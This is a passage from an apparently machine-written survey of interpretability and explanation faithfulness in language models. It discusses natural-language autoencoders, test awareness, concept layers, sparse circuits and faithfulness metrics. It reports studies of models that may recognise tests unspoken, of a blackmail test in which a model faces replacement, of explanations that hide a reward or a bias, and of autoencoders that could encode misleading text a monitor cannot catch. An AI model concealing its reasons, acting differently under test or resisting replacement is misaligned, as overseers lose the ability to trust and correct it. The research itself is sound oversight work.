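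They then checked the account with an attribution graph, which doesn't depend on the verbalizer. Features for "ends with 91" were active while Claude was still reading the problem, so it had indeed calculated the answer early. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both results influenced the final answer, but the early one had a stronger effect, and Claude gave the answer ending in 91.

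The graph is good evidence for where 491 came from, but much weaker evidence about deception, because features for the last digits of a number can't show whether Claude was hiding anything. The researchers based their conclusion about deception on the verbalizer's wording and the tokens where that wording appeared.

### Readings of unspoken test awareness

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. Some models write that they suspect a test, but a model could represent that suspicion without writing it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to have it replaced and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and in the published example its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the verbalizer's text included "this feels like a constructed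 scenario designed to manipulate me".

Nobody can directly check whether Claude believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to make that belief more or less likely and checked whether the verbalizer's descriptions changed accordingly. For each transcript, they ran the verbalizer on 50 random tokens from Claude's responses. They counted the transcript as test-aware if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

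| Manipulation | Expected change in readings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tests with real use | More awareness in tests | Above 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests; 4% in real coding sessions |
| Strengthen or weaken Claude's internal representation of being tested | Up or down to match | Moved as expected on all six tests |
| Rewrite test prompts to be more realistic | Less awareness | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, though several differences were within noise |

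In seven of the ten tests above 5%, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. For the second manipulation, the researchers compared Claude's activations on two similar prompts, only one of which said that Claude was being tested, and then added or subtracted the difference while Claude worked. For the third, they rewrote an exam question about identifying a chemical compound as a casual request from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory.

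The measure is crude. On the blackmail test it detected less awareness than Claude expressed in writing, apparently because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. Even the descriptions of tokens next to a written suspicion did not mention the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the readings to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes something.

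Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the three manipulations show less than this. Something inside Claude tracks the difference between tests and real use, but it could be a representation of artificial prompts or exam formatting rather than a belief about being tested. The second manipulation partly answers them, because it used a direction derived from an explicit statement about testing, but a representation of testing as a subject would respond to that too. The 4% in coding sessions came from two conversations, both about designing evaluations. In those two cases at least, the measure seems to have picked up the topic of the conversation rather than a suspicion of being tested.

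### Identifying an activation without describing it

The main objection to natural-language autoencoders is that rebuilding an activation requires only enough information to identify it. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description in two parts. The first lists apologetic words on which a state is active, such as "sorry", and the second explains the state by giving its purpose, which is to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second part or replacing it with a false explanation would hardly change the reconstruction score.

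The same could happen at the hospital. The explanation "Emergency note, chest discomfort, normal ECG; the model is relying on the ECG" might allow an excellent reconstruction, because the first few words identify the note. The claim that the model is relying on the ECG could be false without making the reconstruction any worse.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general version. Suppose the verbalizer consistently replaces each text z with a different text s(z), and the reconstructor reverses the replacement before it does anything else. Since

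R(s⁻¹(s(z))) = R(z)

every reconstruction is the same as before, and so is every score. But if s exchanges "normal" and "abnormal", a doctor who reads the text will be badly misled. No reconstruction score, however high, can therefore establish that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean.

The proof doesn't show that real autoencoders write in code. Paraphrasing the descriptions of Claude's activations, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so little of the information depended on the exact wording. The warm start and the penalty for leaving its style keep the text close to English, so the quality of the warm start matters. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which an autoencoder that started from implausible descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard one, although about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible.

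Ordinary confabulation is the more pressing problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check claims about the input text, which are the easiest kind to verify. The verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat during training. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, it named a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims in a given description were false.

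### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how far the reconstruction depends on individual claims. Suppose a description mentions a concert in Vienna. The auditor changes "Vienna" to "Prague", leaves everything else alone, and runs both versions through the reconstructor. The claim counts as "grounded" if

r(original text) − r(text with the claim changed) > t

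where r is a reconstruction score, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and t is a small threshold.

The audit covered 1,517 specific claims in descriptions generated by a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B. The autoencoder's average reconstruction score was a high 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and 4.2% at 0.02. Paraphrasing the descriptions barely changed the score, while masking their content words greatly reduced it, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the general subject of the text rather than the details.

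An ungrounded claim can still be true, because the test measures only whether the reconstructor uses it. The test also misses real cases. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, it detected the topic only 28% of the time, so Dingeto treats the 2% figure as a lower bound. The audit establishes, for this one small model, that a high score gives almost no information about whether a particular name, date or place in the description is right.

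Part of the reason is that the activation often lacks the details. Simple probes were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject, so the verbalizer had little to base its details on. Dingeto also trained autoencoders on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose exact contents were known, and found a different fault. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstructor depended on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of that wording.

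### Telling a true account from a false one

Denamganaï tested whether the verbalizer's descriptions help someone decide what is true. To obtain activations, Denamganaï ran real conversations between people and ChatGPT through two models, 96 through Qwen 2.5 7B and 93 through Gemma 3 12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts, for instance of what the user had asked for, and then up to eight alternatives to each by changing one or two claims. Another language model, acting as judge, read the verbalizer's description of one activation near the end of the conversation and picked the account that fitted it best.

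When the alternatives were true accounts of *other* conversations, the judge did well, scoring 0.857 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Against the altered accounts of the same conversation, its score for Qwen was 0.615. Some of that came from clues in the accounts themselves, because a judge given the description of an unrelated conversation still scored 0.563. The gain from the right description was therefore

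(0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563) ≈ 12%

of the possible improvement. For Gemma it was about 25%. A judge that read the conversation itself gained 92 to 100%. An activation oracle did no better than the autoencoder: with its answer to "Describe this text" in place of the description, the judge gained 19%.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the verbalizer. One activation can't be expected to hold every detail of a conversation, and a probe that read the activation directly gained only 17% for Qwen. The transcript's score was also near-perfect partly because a model that had read the transcript chose which rivals to keep.

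In a second experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Denamganaï planted hints in multiple-choice questions and ran each model with and without them to find out when a hint had caused the answer. A simple probe could detect this from the activation, so the activation contained the information. But the verbalizer's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of its influence. An explanation is supposed to reveal causes of this kind, which a transcript may not show.

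### Themes, repetition and rewards for accuracy

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that individual claims are unreliable, and recommend reading the descriptions for their themes. In their checks, claims about the general subject of a text were more often true than claims that named people or quoted passages, and most false claims were related to the subject. They also trust a claim more if it recurs, because when they ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of a text, claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. The references to Russian recurred in this way. Finally, they treat the descriptions as hypotheses to test by other means, as they did with 491.

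These rules are sensible, but the evidence for the first two rules comes from claims about the input text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say explicitly that it does not cover claims about what the model is thinking. A verbalizer that habitually attributes suspicion to a model could do so at every token, and the repetition would make the claim look reliable. Šekrst and Geld add that the third rule is hardest to follow in the cases where it matters most. Researchers could inspect the training data to explain the Russian replies, but they have no comparable record of whether a model is concealing a goal.

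Šekrst and Geld propose a test that could help: edit the explanatory part of a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already done something similar. They asked Claude for a random odd number, while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and applied the difference to Claude's activation, it gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it had not simply pushed Claude towards a particular word. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may have worked like a new instruction, and so not show that the original state was a belief about rewards. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public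 interface.

Another response is to train the verbalizer to be accurate. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained one for Qwen3 8B in the usual way for 500 rounds, then for 50 more with an additional reward. A judge compared each description with the preceding text and with several continuations the model might write. It rewarded specific claims that were correct and penalized false ones. This substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text. The main drawback was that the verbalizer became less likely to report a concept the researchers had added to the model's activations.

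The timing of the reward mattered. When Bazzani and Mossing applied a similar reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. Given an announcement of a Korean-language event at a university, the ordinary version named two universities that the text had not mentioned. The version trained for accuracy throughout described an "academic event or presentation announcement", probably at a university, which was safer but less useful. Adding the reward only at the end of training largely avoided this vagueness.

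The reward also does not address the central objection. The judge was instructed neither to reward nor to penalize claims it could not check, such as those about the model's inner state. A verbalizer trained this way should be more reliable about the text, but this training gives no new reason to expect it to be right about why the model did something.

More ordinary training doesn't solve the problem either. Bazzani and Mossing tracked their autoencoders on several tasks, and all the scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, some kept rising, such as the score for naming a secret word that the model had learned to hide. Others fell, even though the reconstructions were still improving. These included the scores for mentioning a plausible method when the model solved a mathematics problem without writing any steps, and for revealing the period in which a piece of prose was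 written. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that longer training replaces such information with details that are more useful for rebuilding the activation. Developers who train until the FVE stops rising may therefore end up with a tool that is worse for some purposes than an earlier version.

Scores for detecting the influence of a misleading hint hardly changed after the first 100 rounds, whatever Bazzani and Mossing tried. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise, and note that *Would this change your answer?* found no benefit from reading activations over using the transcript alone. Denamganaï's probe suggests that activations do contain this information, at least for the hints in that experiment, because it detected the hint's influence in the activation when the verbalizer did not report it.

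Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead of the verbalizer. The model is trained with small additional predictors so that it keeps chosen content in a form that a simple probe can read. In a model with 160 million weights, 44% of the words that a newly trained verbalizer claimed were in the text were actually there, compared with 6% for a version of the model without this training. The probe was still more reliable than the verbalizer, and the benefit did not extend to content not chosen in advance.

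## The view that models should be built to be explainable

Most of the methods described so far start from a finished model, and ordinary training does nothing to make a model easy to explain. The fifth view is that developers should design models to be explainable. Rudin (2018) gives the best-known argument for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation added afterwards must be wrong for some inputs, because one that matched the model on every input would be a readable version of the model and could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

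A simpler model can mislead people about how another model works even when the two models' predictions closely agree. US courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler model to its predictions, saw that the simpler model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin also notes that three rules about age and past crimes, which anyone can read, predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

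The argument is conclusive only against explanations meant to stand in for the model on every input. "The rating was low mainly because the note was short" can be true without reproducing the hospital's model. Rudin's claim that readable models need not be less accurate is also best supported for tables of meaningful data. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, for instance, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1%. Because a list of three rules cannot write a paragraph, designers of language models make only part of the model explainable, and their choice of part matters a lot.

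### A layer of named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer, placed just before the output, in which each unit stands for a named concept. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built one to classify text. ChatGPT proposed the concepts, such as "overpriced" for restaurant reviews, and the model chose a category by a weighted sum of the active ones. On all four datasets, its accuracy was either higher than an ordinary model's or no more than 0.6 percentage points lower. Switching off "overpriced" changed the classification of 2,726 reviews from negative to positive. A separate model judged that 79% of these reviews did complain about the price.

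Writing text takes more concepts than anyone can list, so for this task Sun and colleagues added unnamed units alongside the named ones. The model's output can then depend on the unnamed units alone. To prevent this, they trained a classifier to detect the concepts from the unnamed units, and trained those units to make the classifier fail. In a model of news writing with only four named concepts, turning up a concept such as "sport" then produced text on that subject 85% of the time, compared with 52% without this training.

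The company Guide Labs released a much larger version, Steerling-8B, in February 2026, with 8 billion weights and over 33,000 named concepts. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes, a language model tagged 44 million passages, the researchers merged the tags into concepts, and a trained annotator labelled over a trillion tokens of text. Steerling learned to activate each concept somewhere in the passages that carried its label.

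Before the output, Steerling splits its activation into three parts:

activation = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The final step from activation to output is linear, so the score of each possible next token splits in the same way. Concept *i* contributes to the score of token *y*

k × (K · W)

where k is how active the concept is, K is the direction the model has learned for it, and W is the list of weights that scores *y*. Suppose the hospital used such a model and "low" scored 5.0. The model might report 2.4 from "minor complaint", 0.3 from "cardiology", 1.6 from unnamed concepts and 0.7 from the remainder. If someone removed "minor complaint" from the sum and left the rest alone, the score would fall by exactly 2.4.

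The parts add up exactly because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. They would add up even if the concepts were meaningless. The Guide Labs researchers acknowledge that a large remainder would make the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". To discourage a large remainder, they randomly drop it during training, and they report that concepts account for 89% of the size of the contributions in the finished model. But that figure combines named and unnamed concepts, and Steerling has three unnamed concepts for every named one.

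Steerling also learns by filling in words hidden behind a placeholder. Hiding a word to test whether it mattered therefore gives the model a familiar kind of input, which meets the second condition in the Guide Labs definition of faithfulness. This method would also help at the hospital, because hiding "normal ECG" would not shorten the note the way deleting it does.

A third feature, tracing output to training data, is easier to misread. Guide Labs' release statement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), says the model can do this for any token. According to the later paper, the system retrieves training passages that resemble the output, and the researchers do not claim that those passages caused it.

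### What a concept's name leaves out

A concept can carry information that its name does not suggest, a fault called concept leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The reported contribution of "sports" would correctly predict the effect of changing that concept, but a reader would not learn that gender was involved. The paper therefore separates causal faithfulness, which concerns the effect of the internal variable, from semantic faithfulness, which concerns whether the name describes that variable.

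The hospital's problem could persist in this form. If "minor complaint" became active partly because the note was short, the explanation would include the complaint but not the note's length. The layer shows exactly how concepts affect the output, but an ordinary multi-layer network still determines which concepts are active. Sun and colleagues' experiment may show mild leakage, since about a fifth of the reviews that changed did not clearly complain about the price.

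The Guide Labs researchers tried to limit leakage by often replacing the model's own concept activations with the correct labels during training, since the labels carry no extra information. They had to phase this out because a model in use has no labels to rely on. A language model rated how well each concept's name fit the tokens that concept favours, and the average score was 3.8 out of 5. The measured overlap between named and unnamed concepts nearly doubled after the final stage of training, in which Steerling learned to follow instructions.

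### The cost in performance

The researchers trained small models with and without the concept layer, across a roughly thousandfold range of computation. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that does not grow with scale. The comparison somewhat favours the concept layer, as they partly acknowledge, because the layer made up about 89% of the weights in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling. This put the smallest models at an unusual disadvantage, so the gap appeared to close quickly as models grew.

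The table compares Steerling with open models of similar size, before and after instruction training. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks before instruction training and six after, so the columns are not comparable.

| Model | Before instruction training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
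| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so the gap is not all due to the concept layer. Still, after instruction training Steerling scores about a quarter below the average of the other five, all from early 2025 or before. A smaller trial also gave direct evidence of a trade-off. Removing the remainder forced every prediction through the concepts, but it reduced the model's abilities so much that the researchers kept the remainder.

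### Networks with most connections removed

A concept layer leaves the rest of the network unexplained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to simplify the whole network. They trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

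For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another registers whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections. It consists of the model's own weights, so it contains none of the unexplained error nodes that appear in attribution graphs.

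Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. This happened in their model and in ordinary models of similar ability. Knowing the mechanism let them predict a failure on inputs they had not tried, which is what supporters of mechanistic explanations hope for.

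Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the leading ones. They could not get far beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They also interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. A 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This strengthens the case for studying sparse models but doesn't reduce the computation they need.

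Gao and colleagues hope instead to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two, in both directions. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second attempt, on a different task, had a weaker effect. This approach also gives up part of the original advantage, because the sparse model is again a stand-in for the model people use.

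### Answers from a program

A third design has the language model write a program and lets an ordinary computer run it to get the answer. Suppose a doctor asks for the dose of a drug given at 10 milligrams per kilogram to a patient whose recorded weight is 154. The model writes

weight = 154 / 2.2

dose = 10 × weight

and the computer returns 700 milligrams. The program is a faithful explanation of the calculation by construction, because running it is what produced the number. Anyone can read it, change the weight and see what happens.

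It doesn't explain why the model took 154 to be in pounds. That choice came from the language model, which is as opaque as before, and if the choice was wrong, the dose would be wrong even though the program ran correctly. The problem is worse for a judgement such as the patient's risk. The model could settle on "low" because the note is short, then write a program that returns "low" whenever the ECG is normal. The computer would run the program exactly as written, but the doctor would still be misled about why the model chose that rating.

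Some programs also contain steps that are neural networks. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* discusses systems that answer a question by chaining modules with names such as "find", "filter" and "find-max-num". The chain is readable, but little guarantees that each module does what its name suggests. Programs are therefore most useful when plain code can handle every step after the question has been translated, which is true of few conversations.

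### Training states to be decodable

Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, is less drastic. It keeps the model's structure and adds the small predictors mentioned earlier, which read the activations at one layer during training and try to recover chosen content, such as whether a given word appeared in the recent text. Training minimizes

L + w × D

where L is the usual loss for predicting text, D is the predictors' loss, and w sets how much D counts. Dingeto then uses newly trained probes to test whether the content can be read, because the original predictors might have adapted to the model in ways that no other reader could use.

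On the artificial stories and marketplace scenes, new probes recovered all the chosen content, new verbalizers described it correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The loss rose by only 0.001 nats. A rise of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. In a real model with 160 million weights, the rise in loss depended on how much content Dingeto chose. The probe score below is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

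| Training | Probe score | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.77–0.80 | none |
| RECAP, 64 words | 0.97–0.99 | 0.010 nats |
| RECAP, 512 words | 0.97–0.99 | 0.14–0.20 nats |

The drop in performance for 64 words is too small to distinguish from zero, but for 512 words it is substantial, probably because each activation in this model has only 768 numbers. Keeping the benefit also requires keeping the predictors during further training, since the content became harder to read within a few hundred steps without them.

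RECAP's main use is to check what a verbalizer writes. Dingeto edited true descriptions to include false words, choosing the edits that lowered the reconstruction score least. A probe on the RECAP model still detected the false words with a score of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model scored 0.51, about the same as guessing.

But the method shows only what an activation stores. In Dingeto's experiments, altering the activation at the chosen layer hardly affected the model's behaviour. If the hospital's developers had thought to make note length decodable, a probe could have read it correctly for every note, and the doctor still wouldn't know whether length had affected the rating.

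### Between designed-in and added-on

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* cites attention as a case where the claim failed. Some older networks gave each position in a text an attention weight, and researchers took a word's weight as a measure of its importance. But earlier parts of the network had mixed information between words, so a large weight on "ECG" could reflect something elsewhere in the note. The weighted sum was easy to read, but researchers misunderstood what was being summed, and concept layers are easy to misread in the same way.

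The paper argues that neither camp has many successes. Models designed to be explainable usually contain black-box parts, and most companies lack the expertise to build them and so use ready-made models. Explanations added afterwards have repeatedly failed tests of faithfulness. It proposes three directions between the two:

- design models so that the faithfulness of an explanation is easy to measure;
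- train models so that explanations of them become more faithful;
- develop models that produce an explanation along with each prediction.

Steerling's training on hidden words fits the first, since anyone can hide the words that an explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes. Hase and Potts's training on counterfactual predictions fits the second. The third is the riskiest, because the model may learn only to write plausible explanations. The paper says both older camps have taken faithfulness for granted, and it urges researchers not to do so with any of the three.

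## Can the faithfulness of an explanation be tested objectively?

All five views need a way to tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one, and researchers have proposed many. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications on automatic measures of an explanation's quality, sorted the measures into 41 groups, and found no consensus on which to use.

Objectivity requires that teams using different tests reach the same verdict, which they will do only if there is one fact about faithfulness that all the tests detect. Researchers usually don't know the true causes of a model's behaviour, as *Would this change your answer?* points out, so they have to change something, which differs from test to test, and see how the model responds.

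### Removing what the explanation names

If certain words decided a model's answer, the model should be unable to reach that answer without them. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, turned this idea into a test that needs no access to a model's weights:

1. The model classifies a text, for instance a film review as positive.
2. It lists the words without which nobody could classify the review.
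3. The researchers replace those words with "REDACTED".
4. In a new conversation, where the model can't see its earlier answers, it classifies the review again and may answer "unknown".

The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the review. In a related check, the model edits the input so that its own answer would change. For example, Llama 2 rejected a job applicant with a biology degree. When asked for a small edit that would make it accept the applicant, it changed the degree to computer science, and it then accepted the edited CV.

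No kind of explanation was reliable across models and tasks. On film reviews, edits of this second kind did best for Llama 2, lists of important words for Mistral, and passages the model had redacted itself for Falcon 40B. Madsen and colleagues concluded that people should not trust such explanations in general. Newer results are more encouraging. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested 62 models with a different kind of edit and found that larger models gave more faithful explanations. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also found larger models better at making edits that change their own decisions. Guiding the models with a rationale produced smaller edits, closer to what people would choose, but these changed the models' decisions less often.

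The removal test assumes that the remaining text gives the model no other way to reach the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model may still predict a sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses one. Madsen and colleagues regard a failed check as less informative than a passed one, because a different prompt might have produced a faithful explanation. They still consider it a serious problem if even one natural way of asking produces an unfaithful explanation, since ordinary users won't try six wordings as the researchers did. A pass can also be uninformative, because a model that redacted the entire review would pass, although Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen.

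### Comparing stated influences with measured ones

Removal tests check only the factors an explanation names. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) also tried to detect factors it omits. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. Over 100 attempts, it chose the woman 74% of the time, citing age, skills and personality. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time, and none of its explanations mentioned gender.

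To measure this systematically, the researchers had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and write versions of the question with one concept changed or removed. They then calculated two numbers for each concept:

measured effect = average over the changed versions of KL(answers after the change, answers before)

stated influence = share of explanations that present the concept as a reason

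KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across concepts. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that matter most, and negative if they mostly cite those that matter least. The table shows the average scores, with 90% credible intervals, on questions designed to elicit social bias and on medical licensing exam questions.

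| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the models is uncertain. The individual cases are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is "generally incompetent". GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined. It always discussed what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, but never mentioned their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues suspect that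 safety training had taught the model to be cautious about social groups, and that its explanations concealed this.

One medical question describes a young woman with signs of an eating disorder who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32), but Claude never cited it in its explanations. It always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. A doctor who read these explanations would be wrong about which details influenced the choice.

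This test assumes that an editor can change one concept without changing the others, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when concepts are correlated. It also assumes that the list of concepts is complete. In the hospital example, GPT-4o would probably list the ECG and the patient's age as concepts in the nurse's note but not the note's length, so the test would miss the main cause of the rating.

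The scores also depend on statistical choices. For the bake sale question, the plain correlation across GPT-4o's three concepts is −0.50, but Matton and colleagues report −0.34. Because each question has so few concepts, they estimate its score partly from the other questions in the dataset. This is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but a team using a different dataset would give the same explanation a different score.

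### Contradicting the explanation

An explanation may rely on a fact that isn't in the input, so that there is nothing to remove. Chuang, Wang and colleagues address this in *FaithLM* (2026) by adding the opposite of the explanation to the prompt. An earlier version of the work, *FaithLM* (2024), gives the example of a model that is asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The model answers "no" and explains that similar poles push each other away. The researchers then ask again, but begin the question with the statement that similar poles pull each other closer. The model now answers "yes", so the explanation passes. More generally,

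score = P(answer | question) − P(answer | contrary statement and question)

where P is the probability that the model gives its original answer. If that probability falls from 0.95 to 0.10, the score is 0.85.

The test assumes that the model changes its answer because the contrary statement removes a reason it had relied on. But a model may change its answer to agree with whatever the prompt asserts. Even if it had memorized that two positive poles repel, it might still answer "yes" when told that similar poles attract. The hospital's model would probably pass the test with a misleading explanation. Its explanation cites the normal ECG, and any sensible model will raise the risk rating if told that the ECG is abnormal. The test would then count the explanation as faithful, although the original rating depended mainly on the length of the note.

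According to a theoretical analysis by Chuang and colleagues, the score is a "sound and discriminative" estimate of faithfulness. However, they define an explanation as faithful if contradicting it shifts the model's prediction, so the analysis can't show whether such a shift reveals what the model originally relied on. The contradictions are also imperfect. In the 2024 version, two automatic classifiers judged whether the contradictions were opposite in meaning to the explanations, and the higher of the two results was only 86% on one dataset and 82% on another.

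The method also uses the score to improve explanations. A second model receives its earlier explanations with their scores and writes a new one, for up to 20 rounds or until contradicting the explanation changes the answer. This favours explanations whose contradictions most affect the model being explained, and these don't necessarily describe its reasoning. The improved explanations were closer to those written by people, but this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

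### A true statement that fails

Suppose a model answers "B" to an exam question, and the prompt contains both a professor's opinion that the answer is B and a leaked answer key that gives B. Either cue alone would be enough to produce this answer, and with neither the model would answer "A". When both are present, both contribute inside the model. If the model then explains, "I chose B because the professor favours it," the explanation is true but incomplete, because it leaves out the answer key.

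| Test | Result | Verdict on the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the professor's opinion | The answer is still B | Unfaithful |
| Remove the answer key and keep the professor's opinion | The answer is still B | Faithful |
| Compare stated and measured influences | The explanation cites a concept with no measured effect | Lowers the score |
| State that the professor rejects B | Depends on how the model weighs the conflict | Could be either |
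| Divide the credit between the cues | Half each | Partly faithful |

The last row uses Shapley values, which average a cue's contribution over every order in which someone could add the cues. If the professor's opinion comes first, it changes the answer from A to B and contributes 1. If it comes second, the answer is already B and it contributes nothing. Its share is therefore

½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

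and the same calculation gives the answer key the other half.

Each test that gives a definite result establishes a fact about the model, and any team that repeated the test would find the same thing. The tests reach different verdicts since "because" can mean either that the answer would have been different without the professor's opinion or that the opinion was enough to produce the answer. Whether the explanation is faithful has a single factual answer only once someone specifies which of these it claims.

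Some of these facts are internal. Another model might use the answer key whenever there is one and the professor's opinion only when there isn't. It would respond the same way whichever cue someone removed, but the statement about the professor would be false for this model. To tell the two models apart, researchers would have to change the internal state that represents the professor's opinion or find another input on which the models behave differently.

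### Disagreement on real models

Faithfulness tests have disagreed in practice. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) noted that tests could conflict and proposed comparing them by their diagnosticity, the probability that a test gives the higher score to the more faithful of two explanations. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) ran several tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results differed widely.

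Parcalabescu and Frank argue that existing tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Most of these tests change the input or the written reasoning and check whether the model's outputs still fit together. A model could produce its answer and its explanation by separate internal processes and still be consistent, so consistency does not guarantee faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank consider it necessary for faithfulness, but the professor example shows that a true explanation can fail a particular consistency check. Their own measure uses Shapley values to compare how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, and they say that it also measures only self-consistency.

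To find out which test is wrong when tests disagree, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such explanations by giving models false beliefs, in most experiments by stating a false fact in the prompt. One copy of a model might believe that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. When asked whether she is a singer, both answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful for the first copy but not for the second.

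The table shows how often each test gave the faithful explanation the higher score. Guessing would give 0.50. All five tests apply to written reasoning.

| Test | Simple facts, Qwen 2.5 7B | Simple facts, Gemma 2 9B | Several steps, Qwen 2.5 7B | Several steps, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
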